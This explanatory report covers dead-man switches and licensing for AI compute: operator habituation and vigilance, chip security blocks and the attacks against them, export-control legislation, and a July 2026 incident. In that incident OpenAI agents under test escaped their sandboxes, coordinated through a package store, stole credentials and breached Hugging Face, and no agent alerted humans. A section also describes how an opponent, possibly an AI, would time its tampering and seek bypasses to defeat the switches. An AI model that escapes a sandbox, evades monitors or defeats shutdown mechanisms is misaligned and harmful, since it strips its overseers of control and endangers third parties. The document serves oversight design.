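In the same example, the valves account for most of the remaining risk and the electronics for well under 1 per cent. If a dead-man switch follows the same pattern, its contactors are a greater risk than its timer. A test that doesn't open the contactors is only partial, like the routine pedal check at Waterfall. *Probability of Failure of Safety-Critical Systems Subject to Partial Tests* (2010) notes that partial tests leave some faults hidden until a full test.

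### Approval as a habit

The one in ten chance of a wrong renewal was an assumption, and evidence from coding assistants that ask permission before running a command suggests it may be far too low. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers did coding work in a test environment. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts.

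Anthropic develops the assistant and published the study to support replacing most of the prompts with an automated check. The testers also had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code, but that was true from the start of each session, so it doesn't explain why the longer sessions went worse. Anthropic says people approve 97 per cent of permission prompts in ordinary use, although most of those are probably harmless.

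Yan's (2026) *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports a smaller experiment in which people were more careful. In one group, 34 people from outside the software industry approved or denied each of 18 actions by a simulated personal assistant. Seven of the actions went beyond the task, and participants approved these in 96 of 238 cases, or 40 per cent. Some of these actions were fairly harmless, which probably inflates the figure. Thirty participants let the assistant phone the airport unasked, but only seven let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

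Yan also tested whether it helps to set rules in advance. Another 35 participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four types of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and approved 67 per cent of the excessive actions that came back to them for a decision. Yan recruited some of this group later, without random assignment, so the comparison between the groups is imperfect. Still, it suggests that a written policy for refusing renewals should specify exactly when to refuse, not just leave it to the operator's judgement.

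In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software developers described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping the review when time was short. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of trouble with AI agents and files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking for approval. In 31, including some of those 80, the prompt had not made clear what the command would do.

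A similar drift appears over months. Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Habituation at the Gate*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed code written by AI agents. Their approval rate rose from 30.1 per cent in the first half of their reviews to 36.8 per cent in the second. Comments per review fell by 22 per cent between the first and last tenths. Approval of code by human authors fell over the same period, so the reviewers had not become more lenient in general. The study was observational, however, and the agents' code may have improved, in which case approving more of it would be sensible.

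Hourly renewal requests come less often than coding prompts, and the gaps may help people stay alert. But an operator would still reach 50 renewals in little more than six eight-hour shifts. A 15-minute interval would shorten the run-on time but quadruple the number of requests, so operators might check each one less carefully.

### Watching for something that almost never happens

Psychologists have studied this kind of inattention since the 1940s, when Norman Mackworth tested people for radar duty. His subjects watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial and reported the occasional double step. The tests lasted more than two hours, and *Revisiting the Concept of Vigilance* notes that even highly motivated people made mistakes. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that detection clearly declined after the first half hour. A telephone call, a half-hour break or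 feedback on performance could reduce or remove the decline, but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

The decline in vigilance typically appears within 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, according to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*. Psychologists still disagree about the cause. For a dead-man switch, the timing suggests that a short check by someone who has been doing something else would work better than an hour of watching a monitor.

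Even when checks are short, people overlook things they rarely see. When Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of searches that contained a target from 50 to 1 per cent, the miss rate rose from 7 to 30 per cent (recounted in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*). *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found a large shift towards answering "absent" when targets were rare. People's ability to tell a target from a distraction did not reliably change, so they were demanding more evidence before reporting a target. The shift tended to be larger in smaller studies, so publication bias may exaggerate the average.

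An operator who needs to refuse one renewal in ten years would have to spot one bad case among 87,600 hourly renewals. Most of the studies used targets in 2 to 5 per cent of searches, and they tested people on images, so they can't provide a precise miss rate for renewals. Their results still suggest, worryingly, that operators may miss the rare case they should refuse. Caruso and colleagues also found a stronger shift when people learned after each search whether they had been right. An operator gets much the same reassurance from every uneventful hour after a renewal.

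Drills might help operators notice rare faults. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, had 102 students look for a letter T among L shapes, with a real target in one search in ten. Adding 50 searches with feedback, many or all of them containing a known target, improved detection in the ordinary searches. Airport security systems already insert fictitious weapons into X-ray images of bags. A data centre could show its operators reports of invented faults and count how often they refused to renew, which would also let the owner measure q.

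In later experiments, though, the benefit was mostly limited to targets like the practice ones, and the case for a dead-man switch rests partly on dangers that nobody foresaw. A drill that leaves the power on after a refusal also needs another bypass around the switch, which someone might leave in place.

Adding a second person may not help either. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on paired searchers as mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that working in pairs was one of several remedies that failed in Wolfe's experiments. Bursts of frequent targets with feedback worked, but they also increased false alarms, which for a dead-man switch would mean more needless stops.

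### Trusting the machine's report

No operator could read everything a large AI system does in an hour, so the operator would probably rely on an automated summary. People tend to accept automated advice even when other evidence contradicts it, which is known as automation bias.

*Augmentation or erosion?* reviews an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues tested how 27 radiologists responded to wrong AI suggestions. The radiologists rated 50 mammograms with the help of what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers, and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The suggestions were wrong far more often than those of a good commercial product, so the results show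 how radiologists respond to bad advice but not how often it would mislead them in a clinic.

A simulated diagnosis study with 223 health professionals also found that diagnoses were less accurate with wrong AI advice than with none, according to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. A randomised trial in real consultations, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, is more reassuring. It compared the notes of doctors who had a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who didn't. An attempt to sort the notes into the two groups did little better than chance, so the doctors were apparently not copying the chatbot. But this comparison doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong assessment.

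### Putting human error rates into the formulas

If each person has an 86 per cent chance of renewing wrongly (q = 0.86), as among Anthropic's testers, requiring two renewals out of three raises the chance of a missed stop from 86 to 95 per cent, and requiring three out of five raises it to 98 per cent. Majority voting reduces errors only when each person is right more than half the time. Requiring everyone to renew would help, but it would take 16 people to bring the chance of a missed stop below 10 per cent. If each of them missed one renewal in 1,000, they would cause about 139 needless stops a year.

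With one operator and hourly renewals, a system that goes wrong would run for about seven hours on average before the operator refused to renew it. The average could be longer, because this estimate assumes that each renewal is an independent chance to notice the problem, and an operator who has accepted a misleading report once may well accept it again. With operator error rates this high, adding a second contactor lowers the hardware risk from 0.0044 to 0.00046 but barely changes the total risk.

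An automated check could help by refusing renewals that a person would approve. In Anthropic's experiment, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 it missed, so 110 would have got past both. If the testers' errors had been independent of the check's, they would have caught about 16, so the commands the check missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too. Using both is much better than relying on a person alone, but the testers added little to the check.

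### An opponent who chooses the fault

The hardware formulas are based on the assumption that faults are accidental and independent of the need to stop. *Functional safety* (2015) explains that IEC 61508 requires the calculation as an estimate of safety against random hardware failures, and requires other work as well. But an intruder, or an AI system with reason to keep running, could choose which fault occurs and when.

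Such an opponent would act just after a renewal, so the owner should plan for 75 minutes rather than 45. It would tamper with a contactor soon after the yearly test, because nobody would check it again for months. It would look for a password or a maintenance bypass that defeats every switch at once, which would raise the common-cause share to 100 per cent and make the second switch worthless. If any one of several people could renew, it would need to persuade only the most trusting of them.

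Failure rates don't account for the choices of someone trying to defeat a switch. A pair of switches with a calculated failure chance of 0.00046 could fail every time against someone who knew where the bypass was. An owner can use the calculation to judge whether a switch is likely to work when nobody is trying to defeat it. To judge it against an opponent, the owner has to work out what that opponent could reach, and have people try to defeat the switch before it is needed.

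## Chips that stop without a fresh licence

An owner who wants to keep the computers running can bypass a contactor between the batteries and the racks, and a smuggler can move the accelerators to a building without one. Some researchers therefore want to put the dead-man switch inside the accelerator, where it would travel with the chip and work whether the power came from the grid or a diesel generator.

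In *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, Petrie (2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, which he calls security blocks, into every accelerator. Each block is a separate dead-man switch. It performs a simple task that the chip needs to work, and stops unless an authoriser keeps sending licences.

### From a random number to an allowance

Each block goes through the same cycle:

1. The block generates a random number, 128 bits long, known as a nonce because the block uses it only once.
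2. The chip collects the nonces from all its blocks and sends them to the authoriser, probably through the chip's owner.
3. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for each nonce with a private key.
4. The block checks the signature against a matching public key, which is part of its circuitry. If the licence is genuine and fits the nonce, the block adds a fixed amount to its usage allowance.
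5. Every operation that the block performs reduces the allowance by one.
6. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing its task until a new licence arrives.

Signing a licence requires the private key. The chip stores only the public key, which can check signatures but not make them, so it contains nothing that would help a thief forge a licence.

The block's task can be very simple. Petrie's smallest example is a switch that reads the first bit of a data packet's address and sends the packet left for a 0 and right for a 1. If many such switches stopped working, data would be misrouted across the chip and the results would be useless. The circuits that carry nonces out and licences in have to work without a licence, but they need little protection because a block's security doesn't depend on anything outside it.

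The nonce prevents an owner from using one licence twice. If a million chips, each with 10,000 blocks, receive two licences per block per day for five years, the authoriser will have signed more than 36 trillion licences, and the chance that a new nonce matches any earlier one is about 1 in 10^25.

The allowance starts at zero every time the chip powers up, so after a power cut the accelerators would do nothing until the authoriser approved a fresh licence. Licensing would serve the same purpose as the hand-reset latch that a switch in the power supply needs.

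The allowance is also measured in operations rather than hours, so a licence that covers one day at full load would last ten days on a chip working at a tenth of its capacity. The authoriser can therefore limit how much work a system does after the last renewal more precisely than how long it stays active.

### Why an off command is not enough

A chip that obeyed a signed "off" message would be much simpler. Petrie rejects that approach because nobody can reliably get the message to a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded and offline, which is how an owner with something to hide would keep it.

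Under licensing, an owner who isolates a chip eventually loses the use of it, because a chip that receives no messages receives no licences and stops when its allowance runs out. Anyone who wants to keep a hidden chip working has to keep contacting the authoriser, who can ask where the chip is and who is using it.

Some data centres are offline for good reasons, such as protecting secrets. Staff there could carry nonces out and licences in on a storage device, but Petrie acknowledges that the outgoing data may worry them. He puts it at about 10 kilobytes, which fits a chip with around 600 blocks. A chip with 10,000 blocks would produce 160 kilobytes. A site with 100,000 of these larger chips would send out 16 gigabytes of random numbers at each renewal, which a security officer could not easily distinguish from encrypted files.

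### What the blocks cost

Most of a block consists of the circuit that checks signatures. Petrie relies on a published design with fewer than 9,000 logic gates. At four transistors per gate that comes to about 36,000, and he allows 40,000 for the whole block. An H100, the Nvidia accelerator he uses for comparison, has 80 billion transistors, so:

10,000 blocks × 40,000 transistors = 400 million transistors

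400 million / 80 billion = 0.5 per cent

Half a per cent is a small amount of extra silicon. The engineering may be the bigger difficulty, since designers would have to fit thousands of extra circuits among the existing ones without slowing the chip. Petrie suggests placing them where signals arrive earlier than needed.

Faulty blocks would also cause needless stops. If each block had a one-in-a-million chance of failing shut in a year, about 1 per cent of chips with 10,000 blocks would lose at least one block that year. In a cluster of 100,000 chips, nearly three chips a day would be affected. Petrie expects manufacturers to control such faults with the methods they already use for other ready-made circuits in a chip. That is plausible, but the blocks would need to be extremely reliable.

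### Ten thousand locks on one chip

In ordinary computer security, an attacker has to succeed only once. Petrie's design is meant to make the attacker defeat all 10,000 blocks, because any block left working still stops the chip.

Suppose an attacker has a technique that defeats a block 99.9 per cent of the time without damaging anything nearby. The technique would almost always work on a chip with one block, but on a chip with 10,000 independent blocks, the chance of defeating them all is 0.999^10,000, or about 1 in 22,000. An attacker who tried it on 10,000 stolen chips of this kind would probably not unlock any.

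Each extra block adds another way for the stop to succeed. In the data centre, all 200 contactors have to open, so each extra contactor adds a way for the stop to fail.

The calculation may slightly overstate the design's security. Petrie sometimes writes that an attacker must defeat every block and sometimes that a majority would do. Manufacturers already sell accelerators with some defective sections turned off, so a chip might still be useful with some of its blocks stuck. A thief with plenty of chips can also tolerate ruining many of them.

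Independence between the blocks matters far more. If all 10,000 are copies of one design, a mistake in it affects every copy, and the chance of defeating them all rises from 1 in 22,000 towards certainty. Petrie therefore recommends mixing several kinds of block in each chip. Some could use different signing methods, including ones that should resist quantum computers. Others could replace the random number with a counter, in case the random number generator is faulty.

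One variant uses no cryptography. The manufacturer loads a long secret into the block and gives the authoriser a copy, and each licence must contain the parts of the secret that the block specifies. Every licence therefore reveals some of the secret, so the block becomes weaker as the chip gets older. In Petrie's example, 100 licences over five years could reveal half of the secret.

### The opponents Petrie has in mind

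Petrie designs mainly against a secret private project with about $1 billion and skilled hardware engineers. He treats a state that possesses the chips as a harder case. The goal is to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 chips or more, so the design can still succeed if an opponent unlocks a handful in a laboratory.

The classes of attack he considers include:

- reusing old licences;
- running programs that avoid the blocks;
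- disturbing a chip so that it makes errors during a check;
- physically altering its circuits;
- extracting secrets from it;
- sabotaging the design or the manufacture;
- breaking the cryptography.

Having many blocks helps most against disturbance and physical alteration, because the attacker has to repeat delicate work thousands of times on each chip. Most circuit-editing tools also can't work accurately on transistors as small as those in modern accelerators.

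Having many blocks doesn't protect against sabotage at the design stage, where one change could weaken every block before manufacturing. Petrie proposes auditing the final design, then taking apart and photographing a sample of finished chips. These checks also matter to buyers, who would want to know that the blocks can't copy their data or shut down on someone else's command.

Petrie's 2025 proposal includes no prototype or measurements, and it estimates the size of the blocks from other researchers' published circuits. The design is credible as engineering because its parts are well understood, but the claim that thousands of blocks would withstand a determined opponent will remain untested until someone builds a chip and independent specialists try to break it.

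### Licensing without a new chip

The idea of licensing chips came before the security blocks. Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed it in *Secure, Governable Chips*, which the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in 2024. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND also proposed it, calling it offline licensing because a chip can check a licence without a live connection.

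In *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, Petrie (2024) designed the simplest licensing scheme he could, which a manufacturer might add by updating the firmware, the basic software built into a chip. Each licence is a small signed file containing a chip's identity number, a licence number and a permitted number of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's work. The chip accepts each licence once, counts its cycles and halts when the licence runs out. Petrie's example licence allows 10^15 cycles, which would last about a week at 1.7 billion cycles a second, roughly the speed of an H100.

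This version needs a chip that runs only firmware signed by the manufacturer, blocks a return to older firmware, and has some memory that an attacker can't easily rewrite. Petrie read Nvidia's public documents as suggesting that the H100 has all three features. He estimated that a first working version would take about three months to develop and a sturdier one about six, with deployment possible within a year.

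Memory limits how often a chip can take a new licence. To avoid accepting a licence twice, the chip has to make a permanent mark for each one it uses, and Petrie guesses that it may have room for only tens or hundreds of marks. With 100 marks and a working life of five years, a chip could take a new licence every 18 days. With only ten, it would need licences that last six months, and a dangerous system might run for most of that time after the authoriser decided to stop it. Petrie suggests instead that the chip send the authoriser a random number each time it needs permission for more work, which requires no permanent record. He later used the same method in the security blocks.

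Owners could also save up numbered licences and use them after the authoriser stops issuing new ones. To prevent this, the authoriser could require proof from the chip that it has used its earlier licences before issuing more. Random numbers make hoarding much harder, since no one can sign a licence for a number the chip hasn't generated yet.

Firmware licensing also has a single point of failure, unlike the later design, which has thousands. One flawed but properly signed firmware version could let owners bypass the licence check for as long as they avoided updating. Petrie thought physical attacks might still be expensive and hard to repeat across thousands of chips. He presented firmware licensing as a stopgap until manufacturers could build stronger protection into the hardware, which he estimated would take two to four years, citing Aarne and colleagues.

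*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, by Petrie, Aarne, Nora Ammann and David Dalrymple, proposes a more ambitious design. A separate processor beside the accelerator would monitor its use, and both would be sealed in an enclosure that protects against tampering. A licence can only allow or refuse more work, whereas this processor could enforce detailed rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run, and prove to outsiders, without revealing the model, that the owner had followed them. It would also have to interpret far more of the chip's activity, which would give designers more chances to make mistakes.

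| Proposal | What it needs | When it could exist | Effect on chips already sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware licensing | Signed firmware, no return to old versions, protected memory | Within a year of starting, by Petrie's 2024 estimate | Works if the owner installs the update |
| Licensing in hardware, as the Center for a New American Security proposed | Stronger protection built into new chips | Two to four years, by the estimate Petrie cites | None |
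| Embedded security blocks | Thousands of new circuits in each chip, and a willing designer | No date given; new hardware typically takes years | None |
| Flexible guarantees | A monitoring processor and a protective enclosure | Depends on developing both | None without added hardware |

Chips already sold have none of these mechanisms, and the owners that a government most wants to control have the least reason to install an update that adds one. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of permission to buy more chips. That might persuade a large cloud company but not a smuggler, who has no warranty.

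Petrie cites an estimate that the total computing power of Nvidia's chips doubles every 10 months. If that continued and every new chip had security blocks, the older chips would provide half of the total after 10 months and about 6 per cent after 40. But those older chips could still do as much work as before, so any system that today's hardware can run could go on running without a licence.

### Who signs the licences

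Petrie leaves open who the authoriser should be, and mentions domestic regulators and countries in an international agreement as options. In his earlier paper, he argued against giving the job to chip manufacturers, because refusing a customer would be bad publicity for them. Manufacturers could still deliver licences that a regulator had approved.

If a million chips each had 10,000 blocks that needed a new licence twice a day, the authoriser would have to sign 20 billion licences a day, or about 230,000 a second. No person could review each one, so a computer would sign them automatically under rules that people had set. A dangerous system would keep receiving licences until somebody noticed the danger and told the computer to stop. The scheme as a whole would therefore work like a kill switch, which needs someone to act, even though every chip contained a dead-man switch.

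To avoid this, people would also have to keep renewing the signing computer's permission to sign, perhaps once a day for each data centre. They could start approving out of habit, as users of coding assistants did, but at least the system would stop if they stopped renewing the permission.

Theft of the private key is the most serious risk to the scheme. A thief could issue unlimited licences, which would defeat every block that trusts the key, however many the chip has. Recovery would be difficult because the public key is built into the circuit and cannot be changed after manufacture. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that one stolen key unlocks only one batch. He also recommends hardware security modules, which are protected devices that sign messages without revealing the key. These make the key hard to copy, but an intruder who takes over the computer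 that sends requests to the module may still be able to get licences signed.

The authoriser could also lose the key by accident. If every copy disappeared, all the chips that depended on it would stop permanently once their allowances ran out, turning a reversible switch into a self-destruct device for the whole fleet. Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places, although each backup is another copy that could be stolen.

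Quorum signing helps protect against both theft and loss of signing keys. Several independent bodies each hold a key, and a licence is valid only if enough of them sign. Suppose there are five bodies, any three of which can issue a licence, and each has a 1 per cent chance in a year of having its key stolen and a 1 per cent chance of losing it. The chance that a thief gets three keys is about 1 in 100,000, as is the chance that the bodies lose three. With a single key, each chance would be 1 in 100.

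As with duplicated contactors, the improvement depends on the failures being independent. Five bodies that buy the same model of security module could all have the same flaw. And if nobody can examine 230,000 requests a second, four of the bodies may sign whatever the fifth has signed.

For network outages, Petrie instead suggests licences that last for days, which would give engineers time to restore the connection or to send licences by satellite or on a storage device. But a chip that always holds three days' allowance can run at full load for three days after the authoriser refuses to renew its licence, however often it normally tops up. An hourly switch in the power supply would stop it within 75 minutes.

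The reserve also disappears when the power goes off, because each block restarts from zero. A storm that cut both the electricity and the network would leave a data centre unable to compute even after its power came back. The owner could arrange an emergency channel to the authoriser in advance, but if the channel were easy to use, it would be an obvious target for anyone trying to obtain licences by deception.

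### The power to refuse

An authoriser that can stop dangerous systems can also stop harmless ones. A government might withhold licences during a trade dispute or to favour a domestic company over a foreign rival. Chips in hospitals and banks would also stop, unless the authoriser could tell them apart from those running a dangerous model.

In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues describe offline licensing as a pause button. They see an advantage in letting governments or an international body halt large AI projects even after the chips have left the factory. Their version measures the calculations a chip performs, and could slow the chip severely instead of stopping it. They expect that manufacturers would include the feature only if a law or treaty required it, and they name forged licences as a main risk.

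Quorum signing would prevent one government from issuing licences to itself, but it could also let some signatories block licences for everyone else. If a licence needs signatures from all five bodies, any one of them can shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. If it needs only one signature, no body can cut off another, but a single careless or corrupt body can license a dangerous system. If it needs three, any three bodies can approve a licence and any three can block it. This is probably the fairest compromise, though an alliance of three would control the chips of the other two.

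A country outside the quorum would have no say, and might prefer slower chips from another supplier to faster ones that foreigners could turn off. But licensing could also make sales easier, as Petrie points out, because the United States might allow exports of licensed chips to customers who can't buy any now. Which effect would be larger depends on how much buyers trust the authoriser, and events in 2025 suggested that some wouldn't trust it much.

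### China's questions and Nvidia's answer

At the end of July 2025, China's cyberspace regulator summoned Nvidia over the H20, an accelerator the company was selling in China. *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a news report of the meeting. The regulator said American AI experts had "revealed" that Nvidia's chips could track their own location and be shut down remotely. The report quoted no technical evidence for this.

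Nvidia replied within days. MLex's *Nvidia defends GPU security again after China summons over alleged backdoors* (2025) identifies the author as David Reber Jr., the company's chief security officer and a former U.S. government cybersecurity official. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs* reports that the company published the reply in English and Chinese. Nvidia was addressing both the Chinese and U.S. governments, since some American policymakers wanted it to add the kind of control that China accused it of hiding.

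Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* states that the company's chips do not have these features and never should. Reber calls a built-in kill switch a gift to hackers, because one flaw could let an enemy disable equipment everywhere. He says the systems that rely on Nvidia's chips include medical scanners, air-traffic radar and traffic management. He accepts remote wiping on a phone because the user controls it, but compares a hardwired kill switch to a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake.

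His historical example is the Clipper Chip, an encryption device that the U.S. National Security Agency introduced in 1993. It was meant to protect messages while letting the government read them with keys held in reserve. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and its existence damaged public confidence.

The Clipper Chip is only partly comparable to Petrie's design. It gave the government a way to read private messages, whereas a security block needs only a nonce and a licence, and outsiders could inspect the block's design. "Single point of failure" is a fair description of the authoriser's key but a poor one of 10,000 separate blocks. Quorum signing reduces the key's weakness without removing it.

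Nvidia already has to guard a key of comparable importance. The H100 runs only firmware with an approved signature, so a thief with the signing key could make harmful firmware look genuine. Owners would still have to install that firmware, whereas under licensing the chips would stop if the owner did nothing. Nvidia's objection to giving an outsider that much power over working equipment is reasonable, though the company also has a commercial reason to object.

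By the end of 2026 Nvidia had taken a step towards tracking its chips. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that on 30 November the company announced it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, a free Nvidia program that helps to detect smuggled chips. Neoclouds are companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power.

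The program can't stop a chip. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it collects read-only data from servers and sends it to a service that Nvidia runs. On the two newest generations of chips, it can cryptographically confirm that the hardware is genuine. Nvidia says the program covers more than 100,000 chips, but has not said when the requirement takes effect or exactly how auditors will verify locations.

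### The Chip Security Act

The U.S. Congress has been considering a related requirement since May 2025, when Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act and members of both parties introduced a matching bill in the House. The legislation is meant to stop smugglers from diverting advanced American chips to China. *Action Alert* (2026), published by FDD Action, an advocacy group that supports the bill, cites a *Financial Times* finding that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips into China in three months.

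The original Senate version came close to the idea of a kill switch. It told two government departments to study ways to "modify the functionality" of illegally acquired chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* argued that manufacturers would in effect have to install a kill switch, which attackers might then use against hospitals and infrastructure. A kill switch was not certain, but if the Secretary of Commerce found any of the studied mechanisms appropriate, he would have to require them in exported chips within two years of the study. This original wording is still visible in the marked-up U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025).

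The sponsors then removed the idea from the House bill. Under the revised U.S. House of Representatives draft, dated July 2025, nothing in the bill directs the Secretary to require a mechanism that may hinder a chip's operation, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". (Geofencing would make a chip stop outside a permitted area.) The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *GOP members applaud committee action advancing Huizenga’s Chip Security Act*.

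*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered in June 2026 as an addition to the annual defence bill, contains the same exclusion. Within a year of becoming law, it would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them illegally. Regular on-site audits could count, as could a trusted company's certificates that all its chips are accounted for. The text applies only to chips for AI data centres, exempts chips inside the United States, and doesn't direct the Secretary to require location checks that need physical changes to the hardware. It doesn't forbid kill switches either, and it leaves the Secretary's other export-control powers unchanged.

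Another permitted mechanism is a location check by "ping". Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains that a trusted server at a known place sends the chip a signal, and the chip sends back proof of its identity. The delay before the reply arrives is used to calculate the chip's maximum distance from the server. A smuggled chip that never answers may alert investigators, but it will keep working, whereas a chip that needed licences would eventually stop without a new one.

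In early December 2026 the bill was close to becoming law. The Senate had included it in its version of the defence bill by November, The Korea Times reported in *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, became the last of the leading lawmakers to approve its inclusion in the final package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Eastland's sources said the bill had changed very little. Congress still had to pass the whole defence bill, which it has done every year for half a century.

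Stronger mechanisms could follow, though slowly. Huizenga's text gives the Secretary two years to assess possible improvements and up to two more to require any of them. Rehman (2026), a critic who wants faster action and claims no legal expertise, notes in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that improved mechanisms might not become compulsory until about four years after the law passes. Even then, the exclusion of kill switches would apply unless Congress removed it.

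The law could still help a future authoriser, because Huizenga's text allows the Commerce Department to record where each exported chip is and who uses it. Rehman wants to make this record compulsory because it could later help countries verify a treaty on AI. An authoriser would also need the record to tell whether a licence request came from an approved data centre or from a smuggler using the centre's name.

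## Who decides on a shutdown, and how fast

Power timers and chip licences stop a dangerous system only if somebody refuses to renew it. The trouble continues for as long as it takes people and machines to reach that decision and carry it out:

time to stop = detection + alert + judgement + order + execution

At each step, the designer can choose what happens if nobody acts.

| Step | With a default of continuing | With a default of stopping |
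|---|---|---|
| Detection | The system runs unless a monitor reports trouble | The system runs only while a working monitor reports none |
| Alert | If nobody answers, the system runs on | If nobody answers, the system stops |
| Judgement | Someone has to show that the danger is real | Someone has to show that the alarm is false |
| Order | Someone with authority has to order a stop | Someone with authority has to approve going on |
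| Execution | A stop command has to reach every machine | Each machine stops unless it receives permission to continue |

Suppose each of the five steps independently fails one time in ten, through inaction or a lost message. If the default at every step is to continue, all five have to work to stop the system, and there is a 41 per cent chance that it keeps running. Changing the default at two of the steps, so that inaction stops the system, cuts that chance to 27 per cent but causes more needless stops.

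### Event, detection and stop in July 2026

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report give an unusually detailed, dated record of a slow shutdown. OpenAI was testing how well several models could hack. The models worked as agents, able to run commands, inside sandboxes, isolated computers that should have kept them off the internet. Agents got out through an internal store of software packages, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data.

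| Date in 2026 | What happened | Days before OpenAI began stopping the tests |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet, and an internal team notices at about this time | 54 |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff see no need to stop the test | 22 |
| 5 July | A second alert follows an outage, and OpenAI takes the package store offline | 14 |
| 7 July | The tests resume | 12 |
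| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | 11 |
| 11 July | Agents enter Hugging Face's production systems | 8 |
| 19 July | A third alert arrives, and OpenAI begins stopping the tests | 0 |

The longest avoidable delay came from a judgement staff made after the activity had been detected. The staff who answered the alert of 27 June correctly traced it to agents that were using the package store as a message board and as a route into the network, but they advised that the test could go on. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning. They may have thought the test was working as intended, since agents in a hacking test are expected to attack things.

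The June responders' findings did not reach the leaders who handled the July outage. According to OpenAI, those leaders did not know about the message board. They repaired the package store and let the tests restart, and the agents were back on the internet within about a day.

According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Hugging Face cut off the intruders on 13 July, six days before the alert that finally led OpenAI to act. On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI did not find evidence that its own agents were responsible until 20 July.

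Carrying out the stop took another ten days. OpenAI blocked the hacking test completely on 20 July. By 23 July staff had reported that all work with the main model's family had stopped, and on 25 July the company ended all training and use of the main model. On 29 July it shut down another saved version from the same family, which it had overlooked. If every running copy had needed a renewed licence, OpenAI could have stopped the overlooked version without finding it, by refusing to approve licences for that family.

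### Thirty minutes to show that an alarm is false

OpenAI has since changed its procedure. An automated monitor examines the agents' actions and their chain of thought, the reasoning they write out as they work. The company aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of the monitor finding something worrying, and it pages them at any hour for the most severe alerts. OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes of the page that the alarm is false.

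The new rule makes a stop the default once responders find that an alert is genuine and among the most severe. In June, responders found that the alert was genuine but decided it did not justify a stop. OpenAI is still defining its severity levels, so it is unclear whether the new rule would have covered that alert.

Because the two half-hours are separate, an incident could run for an hour after the monitor found it, plus the time needed to halt the agents, without anyone breaking the rule. The agents sometimes moved faster than that. At 04:38 UTC on 11 July they extracted secrets from a Hugging Face production machine, and by 05:04 they had posted working credentials for other agents to use.

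OpenAI says its current monitor would have paged staff more than a day before the breach, but no such monitor was running on these tests in July. OpenAI has since used the incident to make its monitoring better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the estimate is a poor guide to how soon the monitor would catch a new kind.

The rule does not help when the monitor misses trouble. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* reports a test in which Anthropic ran its own monitor ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks. The monitor caught eight of the attacks every time and missed 20 every time. Other agents may not raise the alarm either. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to OpenAI that some of its agents refused to join the attack on Hugging Face, but none of them alerted a human.

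OpenAI is also working on a system that would end a test if the paged staff did not respond within a short time. This would be a true dead-man feature, but it would start working only after an alert. To cover detection as well, the test would have to stop whenever the monitor stopped sending a regular all-clear signal. A test could then not run with the monitor switched off. Casar asked OpenAI about reports that monitors had been disconnected during earlier tests, and said no OpenAI document had confirmed or denied them.

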